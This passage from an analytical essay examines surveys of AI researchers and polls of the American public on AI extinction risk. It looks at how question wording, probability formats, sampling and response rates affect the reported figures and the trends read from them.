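This is a good reply if the aim is to measure how widespread a view is. A pollster can count how many people believe in life after death without being able to check whether they are right. But the count is informative only if the answers reflect stable views. If respondents invent a figure on the spot, small changes in the questionnaire or the news could change it even if their beliefs stayed the same.

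There are signs that researchers make up some of their answers. In 2023 their date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 69 years later than their date for machines outperforming humans at every task, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues also asked how much AI progress the world would have lost over the previous decade if funding, computing or another input had been halved. So many people answered 0% or 100% that the team suspected some had misunderstood the question.

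Researchers who sincerely give a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome can have very different overall expectations. More than two-thirds of respondents (68.3%) thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of these optimists still gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome. That group was about a third of the whole sample and more than half of everyone who gave 5% or more, so a count of worried researchers that uses 5% as its threshold would mostly include people who, on balance, expect things to go well.

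### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported an experiment on stated probabilities. The institute had held a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events, estimated the risk of human extinction. It also surveyed 912 college graduates recruited through the survey website Prolific. The graduates gave a median probability of 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Their answers fell between those of the superforecasters, who gave 1% and 0.38%, and the specialists, who gave 6% and 3%.

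In a follow-up, members of the same sample first saw ten known probabilities, including those of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The respondents then estimated each risk by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Risk by 2100 | Median, as a percentage | Median, as "1 in X" | Reduction |
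|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The estimates fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. People who had typically put the chance of extinction from AI at 2% now thought it less likely than a particular baby growing up to be president.

Karger's team introduced the examples and the new format together, so it isn't clear which change was responsible. Percentages are awkward for very small chances because they need decimals, but *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers comparing "1 in 500" with "1 in 700" may take the larger number for the larger risk. It recommends presenting a probability in more than one format.

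The examples themselves had at least some effect on the answers. In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes further work in which his team removed the least likely examples. Several people then gave the lowest probability still on the list. Karger thinks they may have been badly calibrated, or may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low. If they meant only that, the answer of 1 in 30 million measures their beliefs no better than the answer of 2% did.

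He also recalls that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked in an interview for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist, then put it at about 15%.

Grace argues that the experiment doesn't undermine ESPAI. Someone whose real estimate is 0.0001% but who feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also answered 10% or 50%, and it is unlikely that they all meant a minuscule chance. These are good arguments against a simple rounding error. But Karger's participants gave a median of 5% for extinction from any cause, and then a median of 1 in 15 million, so they evidently weren't rounding up from a fixed tiny number. The question seems to have partly produced their answers, and Grace's argument doesn't rule out the same effect on researchers.

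She adds that if people abandoned high estimates once they had considered other rare events, those who had thought longest about AI should give the lowest probabilities. In ESPAI, they give similar or somewhat higher ones. But people who were already worried probably thought about AI more, which makes this comparison less persuasive.

Her remaining objection is that the effect is extreme and that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed it only once. Even if it is real, the lower answers are not necessarily more reliable. Both points are fair. Karger's further work with fewer examples gives some evidence about the mechanism, but it came from the same team and also involved members of the public. When Rodriguez and Harris published the interview in September 2024, Karger's team had not tried the method on specialists or superforecasters. It had begun testing how best to ask about small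 probabilities whose true values are known, such as deaths from lightning, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers.

ESPAI has asked for percentages in every wave, so the format cannot by itself explain a change between waves. It could undermine claims about how many researchers are concerned, because the share giving at least 10%, for example, would be far smaller if many respondents would answer one in a million when asked differently. AI researchers are probably more used to small probabilities than the average graduate, so the effect may be weaker among them. Grace's team already randomly assigns different versions of its questions, so it could test this by showing some respondents Karger's examples first.

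## Public polls from 2021 to 2024

When AI became major news in 2023, pollsters rushed to ask Americans about it. Most of the questions were new, so the answers could not show whether opinion had changed. But Monmouth University, the Sentience Institute and Pew Research Center each asked some of the same questions before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Of these, only Monmouth's was about the survival of humanity.

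### Worry about the human race in 2015 and 2023

Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) asked Americans how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". The institute had used the same wording and four answer options in its 2015 poll, and interviewers telephoned a national sample both times.

| | 30 March to 2 April 2015 | 26 to 30 January 2023 |
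|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 1,005 | 805 |
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |
| Very or somewhat worried | 44% | 55% |

The share who were very or somewhat worried rose by 11 points. Monmouth gives a margin of error of 3.1 points for 2015 and 5.7 for 2023, but only the 2023 figure allows for weighting. Pollsters weight answers so that the sample matches the population in age, education and so on, which makes the results less precise. A simple random sample of 805 people would have a margin of about 3.5 points, so the adjustment widened the 2023 margin by a factor of 1.65. If the same factor applied in 2015, that year's margin was about 5.1 points, and the margin on the difference between the two polls is

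√(5.1² + 5.7²) = 7.6 points

The rise is larger than that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points.

The 2023 sample was older, and older people were more worried, so part of the rise could be a composition effect:

| Age | Share of sample, 2015 | Share of sample, 2023 | Worried, 2015 | Worried, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 32% | 28% | 42% | 46% |
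| 35 to 54 | 36% | 33% | 43% | 55% |
| 55 and over | 32% | 39% | 49% | 61% |

In Kitagawa's formula, the change in the age mix contributes −0.04 × 44 − 0.03 × 49 + 0.07 × 55, or about 0.6 points. The rise within age groups contributes about 9.6 points. Rounding probably explains why the two add up to slightly less than 11. Ageing therefore explains almost none of the change. The rise looks smaller among the under-35s, but the age groups are too small to be sure.

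The increase in how many Americans had heard about AI does not by itself explain the rise in worry. Between 2015 and 2023, the share who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI rose from 12% to 35%, while the share who had heard nothing fell from 35% to 13%. But people who had heard more were not much more or less worried. In 2015, 44% of those who had heard a lot were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. If each group had kept its 2015 level of worry, the change in the groups' sizes would have lowered the total by one point, to 43%. In 2023, Monmouth University Polling Institute also found similar levels of worry among people who followed AI news closely and people who did not. News coverage may still have raised worry in all these groups, for example by changing what people heard.

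Answers to other questions in the two polls barely changed. The share expecting AI to do society more harm than good was 42% in 2015 and 41% in 2023. The share expecting it to hurt jobs and the economy rose from 72% to 73%, and the share expecting it to hurt quality of life rose from 54% to 56%. This makes it less likely that the 2023 sample simply contained more pessimistic people.

But it does not rule out an effect of question order. In both polls, the three questions that showed no change came near the start of the questions about AI. Before the question about the human race, interviewers in 2023 also asked questions that were not in the 2015 poll, about ChatGPT, cheating at school, news articles written by AI, facial recognition and whether a federal agency should regulate AI. If these questions alarmed people, worry about the human race would rise while the earlier answers stayed the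 same, which is what Monmouth found.

Some evidence counts against this explanation. Monmouth asked in both years whether AI should perform five tasks, and in 2023 those questions came after the ones on ChatGPT. Opinion became clearly more negative only about armed drones, and support for self-driving delivery trucks rose slightly, so the ChatGPT questions don't seem to have made people more negative about AI in general. The question about a regulator could still have had some effect because it came immediately before the one about the human race. Someone who has just considered whether AI needs regulating like medicines may find it easier to imagine AI as a threat.

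The polls also don't show when worry rose. Monmouth finished interviewing about two months after ChatGPT's release and about two months before the open letter calling for a pause, so neither that letter nor the later statement on extinction can have caused the rise. ChatGPT could have caused it, since 60% of respondents had heard of products like it. But worry could also have grown slowly over the eight years, or reached its 2023 level by 2018.

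### Harm to people in the AIMS survey

The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The survey mostly covers how Americans think people should treat AI systems, especially ones that might have feelings, but it also includes questions about whether AI may harm people. For each wave, the institute draws a new sample from online panels and weights it to match the census.

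| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First main wave | November to December 2021 | 1,232 | A year before ChatGPT |
| Second main wave | April to May 2023 | 1,169 | After the pause letter |
| One-time supplement on safety | May to July 2023 | 1,099 | Mostly after the extinction statement |
| Third main wave | November to December 2024 | 1,099 | Two years after ChatGPT |

Humanist Perspectives dates the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction to 30 May 2023, two months after the pause letter. The second main wave was therefore nearly over when the statement came out, although it continued into June according to a Sentience Institute summary.

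*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2023) reports that its index of perceived threat was significantly higher in 2023 than in 2021. The index combines three statements: that robots or AIs may be harmful to the respondent personally, to people in the USA, and to future generations. The questionnaire had barely changed, apart from the instructions for two questions about dates.

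Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 questions and indices between the 2021 and 2023 waves. With that many comparisons, about five would pass the usual test of significance by chance even if opinion had not changed. The team therefore applied a correction that limits the share of false positives among the results it reports as significant. Nine comparisons remained significant, including the threat index, so the rise in that index is probably real. The other 84 did not, and the team concludes that public opinion in 2023 was "largely consistent" with 2021. The Sentience Institute's summary for a wider audience says Americans were significantly more concerned than before ChatGPT. Both descriptions are defensible, but a reader who saw only the summary would imagine a larger shift.

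People also reported significantly more exposure to stories about AI and attributed more mental capacity to existing systems, particularly analytical thinking. Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) describes a separate survey, also from 2021 and 2023, in which Americans became more confident in what AI can do. Perceived threat may have risen because people see more capable machines as more dangerous, but neither survey can show this because neither followed the same individuals over time.

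More importantly, "harmful" covers more than extinction. Someone who expects AI to take her job can agree that it may harm her personally, and someone who worries about false information can agree that it may harm future generations. We therefore can't tell from the rise in the index whether people had begun to fear extinction or lost income.

The supplement, *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023), asked whether respondents agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and the Sentience Institute reports that 48% did. The survey was run only once, so there is no comparable figure from before ChatGPT. The project's scholarly article, *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), combines the supplement with the first two main waves, for a total of 3,500 respondents, but the combined data cannot show a trend in concern about extinction because only the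 supplement included that question.

The third main wave, in late 2024, used the same kind of sample as the earlier waves. The threat index averaged 4.72 on a scale up to 7, which suggests mild agreement that AI may be harmful. In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) mainly use this wave to compare two sources of respondents, and advise caution about the trends since 2021.

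### Concern about AI in daily life

Pew Research Center asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives all six readings:

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
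|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 14-point rise in the concerned share between the 2022 and 2023 readings is the clearest sign of a change in public mood in 2023. The share then stayed within two points of its new level for three years. Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023) reports that Pew surveyed 11,201 people between 31 July and 6 August 2023, after both open letters had appeared. Pew surveyed 3,488 people in June 2026. Before allowing for weighting, the margin of error on the difference between the 2023 and 2026 surveys is about 1.9 points. For surveys of this kind, the margin on a 14-point rise would be a few points at most.

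The question measures general unease rather than fear of extinction. It is about AI in daily life, which brings to mind jobs, privacy or customer service. Pew Research Center says job loss was already one of the top reasons for concern in 2021. The share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years was 64% in 2024 and 71% in 2026, so some people in the concerned group may not be thinking about extinction at all.

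The question also asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so part of the rise in concern could reflect declining excitement rather than greater worry. Someone who felt equally concerned and excited in 2022 and then grew bored with AI would join the "more concerned" group in 2023 without being any more worried. The share who were mainly excited fell from 18% to 10% between 2021 and 2023.

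The lack of change since 2023 is just as hard to interpret, because the question has no answer stronger than "more concerned than excited." Someone who was mildly more concerned than excited in 2023 and terrified of extinction by 2026 would have given the same answer in both years.

Monmouth's results suggest that fear for the human race can change separately from general unease about AI. Worry about humanity's existence rose 11 points between 2015 and January 2023, but the share expecting AI to do more harm than good did not rise. Monmouth also cites a 1987 Cambridge Reports poll in which 39% of Americans already expected more harm than good from AI.

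Pew has also asked its question in other countries. Jungco (2025), in *Americans Lead the World in AI Anxiety, Pew Study Shows*, reports a survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with close to half in the United States. American polls therefore should not be treated as world opinion. Because this was a single survey, it cannot show whether concern in those countries had grown.

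### Why single polls from 2023 ranged from 4% to 83%

The polls that had no earlier wave gave very different results for the same public. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often works on causes linked to effective altruism, surveyed 2,444 American adults recruited through Prolific, the website that also supplied the graduates in Karger's experiment. Elsey and Moss designed the questions partly to test other pollsters' results. Most of the figures on extinction in their report, *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), were low.

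YouGov had asked 20,810 adults earlier that month how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The highest figure came from a YouGov poll of voters that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) commissioned that summer. According to the Benton Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* (2023), 83% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event.

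| Poll, 2023 | What respondents said | Time limit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, August | AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event | None | 83% |
| Monmouth University Polling Institute, January | Worried that AI could threaten the human race's existence | None | 55% |
| Sentience Institute, May to July | Agree that AI is likely to cause extinction | None | 48% of those with an opinion |
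| YouGov, April | Concerned that AI will end the human race | None | 46% |
| YouGov, April | Extinction from AI is very or somewhat likely | None | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely | 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Extinction from AI is at least moderately likely | 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | AI is the most likely cause of extinction | None | 4% |

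The apparent trend across these polls depends on which ones are compared. Fear of extinction would seem to have fallen sharply between the Monmouth poll in January and the Rethink Priorities poll in April, even though the pause letter made headlines during those months. It would then seem to have risen sharply by the AIPI poll in August.

Time limits made a large difference. In a single Rethink Priorities survey, the share rose from 9% when the question covered 10 years to 22% when it covered 50, so neither the date nor the source of respondents can explain the rise. Elsey and Moss point out that YouGov's question about likelihood had no time limit, so people may have been thinking of the very distant future. That probably explains some of the remaining 22-point gap between the two organisations. The answer labels could explain more of it, because someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction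 might call it "somewhat likely" but not "moderately likely".

Elsey and Moss also object to the word "concerned", which could mean that a respondent thinks extinction is probable, thinks it would be terrible, or feels anxious about it. A person who gives extinction a 1% chance can reasonably be very concerned, since everyone would die. The objection is sensible, but replacing "concerned" with "likely" seems to have made surprisingly little difference in the polls. YouGov found that 46% were concerned and 44% thought extinction at least somewhat likely. When the Sentience Institute used YouGov's wording in its supplement, 52% were concerned, compared with the 48% who agreed that extinction was likely. Many respondents may have used both questions to say how they felt about AI.

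Question wording seems to matter for comparisons between groups. Monmouth found that worry rose with age, while in the Rethink Priorities survey older people were less likely to think that AI might cause extinction. The samples and time limits also differed, but asking about worry and asking about likelihood could clearly give opposite results on which generation is more alarmed.

AIPI's 83% does not show how many people expect extinction. AIPI asked whether AI "could" cause a "catastrophic event", and a person can agree with that while thinking the chance is one in a million. A catastrophic event might also be a crash of the power grid, and many people who accept that possibility may consider extinction absurd. Monmouth's wording is milder than YouGov's because something can pose a threat to the human race without ending it.

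How a poll treats people with no opinion can also add several points to its result. Pauketat and colleagues left out everyone who had no opinion when they calculated their 48%. In GovAI's 2018 survey, 18% of Americans chose "don't know" when asked about the long-run impact of advanced AI. If the same share had no opinion on extinction in 2023, the 48% would be only 39% of all respondents. Monmouth's interviewers did not offer "don't know" as an answer, and at most 1% of people volunteered it. Some of those who answered "somewhat worried" or "not too worried" would probably have chosen it if it had been offered.

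Asking people to agree with a statement may also inflate the result, because some respondents tend to agree with whatever a survey presents. In the supplement, the Sentience Institute reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, while 37% agreed with the reverse statement, that they opposed it. These shares add up to 108%, which is a sign of this tendency, since consistent answers would total about 100%. The statement about extinction had the same format, so its 48% may also be a few points too high.

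The lowest figure in the table comes from yet another question. Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, and 4% chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. Someone who thought AI had a 20% chance of wiping out humanity and nuclear war a 25% chance would choose nuclear war, so the 4% excludes many people who take extinction from AI seriously.

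These figures don't show how often people think about the danger outside surveys. Rethink Priorities came closer to measuring this by asking how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and society. An estimated 72% worried only a little or not at all. Elsey and Moss concluded that a large share of people can say they are very concerned about the end of humanity without being emotionally caught up in it.

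### What the choice of sample adds

Rethink Priorities also used an unusual sample, recruited from Prolific. It estimated opinion within many demographic groups and weighted each group by its size in the population. That works well if people on Prolific think like others of the same age, sex and education, but the third wave of AIMS gives reason to doubt that they do. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to their usual sample and to 1,510 people from Prolific. The Prolific group had much more experience with AI (64% had talked with an AI, compared with 29% of the usual sample). Its average on the threat index was also lower, at 4.47 instead of 4.72.

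The team then tried to explain this gap with a method closely related to Kitagawa's. Taken together, the measured differences in age, income, politics and experience with AI predicted that people on Prolific would feel slightly more threatened, the opposite of the observed gap. Weighting by such characteristics would therefore not have closed it. The gap may mean that Rethink Priorities' estimates are too low, but a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale is too small to explain much of the difference between Rethink Priorities' 9% and YouGov's 44%.

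On another question, Monmouth found that 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities used similar wording and estimated 48%. Public opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in that time, but the sample and the description of AI may both have affected the results. Elsey and Moss call this their largest departure from earlier polls and can't fully explain it. They had offered more gradations of good and harm, and Monmouth had described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", which may remind people of hostile machines in films.

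The sponsors' views explain the differences between the polls less convincingly. A sponsor that wants the public to take AI risk seriously has a reason to choose questions that produce high numbers. AI Impacts describes AIPI as an advocacy organisation that favours caution, and AIPI's question did produce high numbers. But AI Impacts warns that Rethink Priorities may have an agenda too, and Rethink Priorities published the lowest figures.

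Wording had less effect on opinions about policy. Support for a pause on some AI research was between 58% and 61% in three versions of YouGov's question, including one that gave the opponents' view, and 51% in the Rethink Priorities survey. This ten-point range is substantial but far smaller than the range for extinction. Respondents may find it easier to say whether companies should stop for six months than to estimate the probability of human extinction.

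Rethink Priorities also asked people to guess how many Americans thought extinction within ten years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while only 9% of respondents said they thought so. Americans may have overestimated how common the belief was, perhaps because they kept hearing about it. Or some respondents may have hidden their own fears to avoid seeming unhinged, and guessed more honestly about others. Elsey and Moss could not tell which explanation was right.

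YouGov's question about the end of the human race came closest to showing a trend within 2023. The figure was 46% in YouGov's April poll and 52% in the AIMS supplement between May and July, a six-point gap that is about twice the sampling margin. The extinction statement and its publicity could have caused a rise. But the supplement's respondents might have been more cautious about AI from the start, since 69% of them supported a six-month pause, against about 60% in YouGov's polling. They were also answering a questionnaire focused on risk and safety. YouGov has since repeated the question itself, up to 2026, so comparisons among its own polls at least don't involve a change of pollster.

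## The December 2024 researcher survey and later expert panels

Katja Grace's team ran the fourth ESPAI wave in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The median answer to the broadest version of the direct extinction question had doubled, from 5% to 10%. The results came out during a month of unusually prominent warnings about AI. According to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, the researcher Jacob Coxon had just left Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, and Anthropic's chief executive had called for slower development. The survey respondents had given their answers 21 months before publication, so the doubled median was not a response to these warnings.

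The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the fullest press account in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The survey team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at the six venues used in the previous wave. It received 2,052 responses, or 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Because the venues did not change, comparing this survey with the previous wave avoids the problem that complicates any comparison of 2022 with 2023.

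Portfolio and SMARTmania report the answers to the direct question but not to the overall-impact question, so the figures below can't show whether the median for an "extremely bad" impact of HLMI was still 5%.

### The direct question in 2023 and 2024

| Direct extinction question | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadest version, median | 5% | 10% |
| Broadest version, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
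| All three versions, number of answers | 2,637 | 1,489 |
| All three versions, mean | 16.6% | 18.2% |
| All three versions, share at 10% or more | 47% | 51% |

The combined figures for 2023 are averages of the three versions, weighted by the number of answers to each. The weighting hardly matters, because with equal weights the share of answers of 10% or more would still be about 47%.

The 2023 and 2024 shares can be compared because both must count respondents who gave a probability of 10% or more, although the 2023 wording suggests otherwise. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes the 2023 preprint as saying that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave a probability "greater than 10 percent". The distinction matters because so many people answer exactly 10% that including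 them could change the share by a lot. The 51.4% figure is for the version about loss of control, which had a median of exactly 10%. If more than half of the respondents had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10%, so the 2023 shares must include people who answered exactly 10%.

The share of respondents who answered 10% or more rose by about four points, with a margin of error of 3.2, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The rise in the means is less certain. The combined mean rose by 1.6 points, with a margin of about 1.6 if individual answers had a standard deviation of about 25 points in both waves. The mean for the broadest version alone rose by 2.1 points, with a margin of about 2.2, also assuming that half of the respondents received that version, as in 2023.

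On the same assumption, the other half, who received one of the two narrower versions, averaged about 18.1%, up from 16.9%. The mean rose in both halves of the sample, so an odd reading of the broadest version can't fully explain the increase. Still, a rise of one or two points is about as large as the differences that small changes in wording produced within the 2023 wave.

### How small a shift can double the median

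In 2023, 47% of respondents to the broadest version of the question gave a probability of 10% or more. If a few more in every hundred had done so, the median would have doubled from 5% to 10%. People rarely answer 6%, 7% or 8%, so a median that rises above 5% usually goes straight to 10%.

Take 100 invented researchers, of whom 47 answer 10% or more, 20 answer exactly 5% and 33 answer less. Ranked from lowest to highest, the middle two people both answer 5%. Now suppose four of the twenty go from 5% to 10%:

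| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer less than 5% | 33 | 33 |
| Answer exactly 5% | 20 | 16 |
| Answer 10% or more | 47 | 51 |
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Change in the mean | | +0.2 points |

Four people have each moved by five points, and the other 96 have not changed their answers at all.

The actual mean rose by ten times as much as in this example, so a few people going from 5% to 10% would explain only part of the change. The remaining 1.9 points could have come from five respondents in a hundred raising their estimates by 38 points each, from everyone raising theirs by about two points, or from new respondents being more pessimistic than those they replaced, all of which are consistent with the published totals.

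Across the three versions, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%. For the overall mean to be 18.2%, these respondents would have to average about 27% if everyone else answered as high as their category allowed, and about 60% if everyone else answered as low as possible. One or two more respondents per hundred at the high end can raise the mean by as much as the whole observed rise while barely changing the median.

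The median answer to the loss-of-control version was 10% in both 2022 and 2023. An article that led with that version could not have reported a doubling unless its median had also changed. The claim "Researchers' estimate of extinction risk doubled" is therefore true of one statistic for one wording. The share who gave at least a 10% chance rose only from 47% to 51%.

### Whether different people answered

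Even a statistically significant rise among respondents may not be a rise among researchers. Here, "concerned" researchers are those who gave at least a 10% chance on the direct question. Their share of respondents rose from 46.7% to 51%, so the odds rose from 0.876 (46.7/53.3) to 1.041 (51/49), a factor of 1.19. By the rule for unequal response, a change in who answered could produce this rise on its own if concerned researchers' response rate, relative to that of other researchers, rose by the same factor.

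If nobody's opinion had changed, concerned researchers would thus have needed to become 19% more responsive relative to everyone else. The starting point doesn't affect this:

| Response rate of concerned researchers relative to others, 2023 | Ratio needed in 2024 | True share concerned in both years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.19 | 47% |
| 1.5 | 1.79 | 37% |
| 2.0 | 2.38 | 30% |

In the first row, about 11.3% of concerned researchers and 9.5% of the others would have responded to the survey email in 2024. That difference of less than two percentage points would account for the whole change.

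A shift this small is plausible. Some researchers had publicly criticised the 2023 questions as alarmist, and if people who agreed with them recognised and deleted the next invitation, the ratio would have risen. But it could also have fallen. If concerned researchers were 1.5 times as likely as others to respond in 2023 and only 1.2 times as likely in 2024, the true share rose from 37% to 46%, more than twice the increase the survey recorded.

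The fall in the response rate from 15% to 10% leaves more room for such shifts but doesn't imply that one took place. If both groups became a third less likely to respond, the ratio would stay the same. To produce the result in the table's first row, the response rate would have had to fall by about 25% among the concerned and 37% among the rest.

Some of the fall may also come from how the team counted. The 15% rate for 2023 excludes addresses that didn't work, and including them lowers it to 14%. If the 19,874 invitations sent in 2024 include messages that bounced, the like-for-like drop is from 14% to 10%.

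A bigger difficulty is that the team removed 472 people in 2024, or 23% of everyone who responded. It cannot have removed a similar share of the 2,778 respondents counted in 2023, because 2,637 of them appear in the published results for the direct question. At most 5% could have dropped out for any reason, including giving up before reaching that question. Unless the team had already removed the people invited by mistake before counting the 2,778, the 2023 figures include them and the 2024 figures do not.

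How much this matters depends on how the wrongly invited people answered. If they also made up 23% of respondents in 2023, and 32% of them gave a probability of 10% or more, the share among correctly invited researchers would already have been 51% that year (0.77 × 51 + 0.23 × 32 = 47). The whole four-point rise would then come from cleaning the data. If 60% of the wrongly invited people had given 10% or more, the share among correctly invited researchers would have been 43% in 2023, and it would have risen by eight points instead of four.

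People outside the field might well find extinction less plausible than AI researchers do, in which case the filter explains some of the rise. Or they might be more worried because they know less about the technology. Grace's team could find out by applying the 2024 filter to the 2023 respondents, or by giving the 2024 results for all 2,052 people. They could also compare the answers of people who took part in both surveys. Many authors publish at these venues year after year, so a fair number were probably invited to both.

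The safest reading is that a slightly larger share of respondents were concerned in December 2024 than in October 2023. The increase could plausibly reflect a modest change of opinion in the field, but a modest change in who answered, or in whom the team counted, would produce the same result. The data don't fit a doubling or collapse of concern, unless response patterns changed far more than there is reason to think.

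### Staff of the leading companies

According to Portfolio, the organisers think researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. This is a problem because people use the survey to judge warnings from inside the industry, and many of the people giving those warnings are no longer in the sampling frame.

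The underrepresentation of company researchers probably has little effect on the overall share. If they should make up an extra 5% of the sample and all of them would give at least a 10% chance, the share would rise from 51% to 53%. If none of them would, it would fall to 48%. That would bring the median below 10% again, because the share is so close to half that a small change in the sample can shift the median across 10%.

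Researchers who stopped publishing, and so left the sampling frame, could also have affected the trend. For their absence to explain the whole rise, at least 8% of the 2023 respondents would have had to be company researchers who all gave a probability below 10% and were all missing by 2024. If those who left were instead more worried than average, the actual rise was larger than the measured one.

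Public statements by insiders can't fill the gap. SMARTmania describes video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Palisade had published only these 12 of its 22 interviews at that point. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those who agreed mostly had something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

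These interviews show that some insiders had become willing to state such figures on camera, but not how many of their colleagues agree. Nanda's lower bound is also the median answer in the ESPAI sample. Around half of the published researchers who responded had privately given that figure or a higher one almost two years earlier, although the survey asked about a broader event than his, one that includes permanent disempowerment.

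### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month, so unlike ESPAI it can in principle show who changes their mind. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the experts. The institute also questions the general public and superforecasters. Superforecasters also took part in its 2022 tournament on extinction.

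A panel of this kind draws on a different population from ESPAI. An economist who studies automation may qualify as a LEAP expert without having published at a machine learning conference, and a doctoral student with one NeurIPS paper is eligible for ESPAI. A difference between the two surveys' results would therefore not be evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

Many of the panel's forecasts concern AI progress. In a round that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median dates for a 50% chance as 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts did, yet those in the 2022 tournament had given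 extinction from AI a much lower probability than specialists had (0.38% against 3%). The two studies surveyed different people four years apart, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that people who expect fast progress also fear extinction.

Late that spring, the institute also asked for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article from September 2026. Bloomberg's journalists considered the institute's surveys the best attempt they knew of to quantify the danger. They thought AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds are still disturbingly high.

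This question has a lower threshold than the tournament's question about extinction. The deaths of a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, would be worse than any disaster on record but would leave more than seven billion survivors. The question includes extinction, but most of the catastrophes it covers would fall short of that. A forecaster whose views hadn't changed since 2022 should therefore give it a higher probability than the tournament's question, perhaps a much higher one, and comparing the two sets of figures would show a rise due only to the lower threshold.

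A fair comparison requires the same event, deadline and type of forecaster. People who cite the tournament often leave out the type of forecaster. For instance, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that the tournament put the risk of extinction from AI this century at nearly 3%. That was the specialists' median, and the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of it. Someone who compared the 3% with a later figure from superforecasters would mistake the difference between the two groups for a fall in concern.

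Some LEAP questions ask panellists to predict what the panel itself will say at a later date, because the institute can't wait until 2100 to score its forecasters and vague outcomes may never have an agreed answer. In one early question of this type, the average expert thought 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that the state of AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The first version of the report presented this predicted share as a probability. The institute changed the wording after a reader objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, a forum post from November 2025.

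The objection was correct. Suppose every expert is sure that 23 panellists in 100 will choose "rapid" and the rest will choose something slower. The average answer is then 23%, even though no expert thinks a majority could choose "rapid". The question about deaths does ask for a probability, so anyone looking for a trend in LEAP has to check whether each figure is a probability or a predicted share of panellists.

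### How low the bar for catastrophe can be

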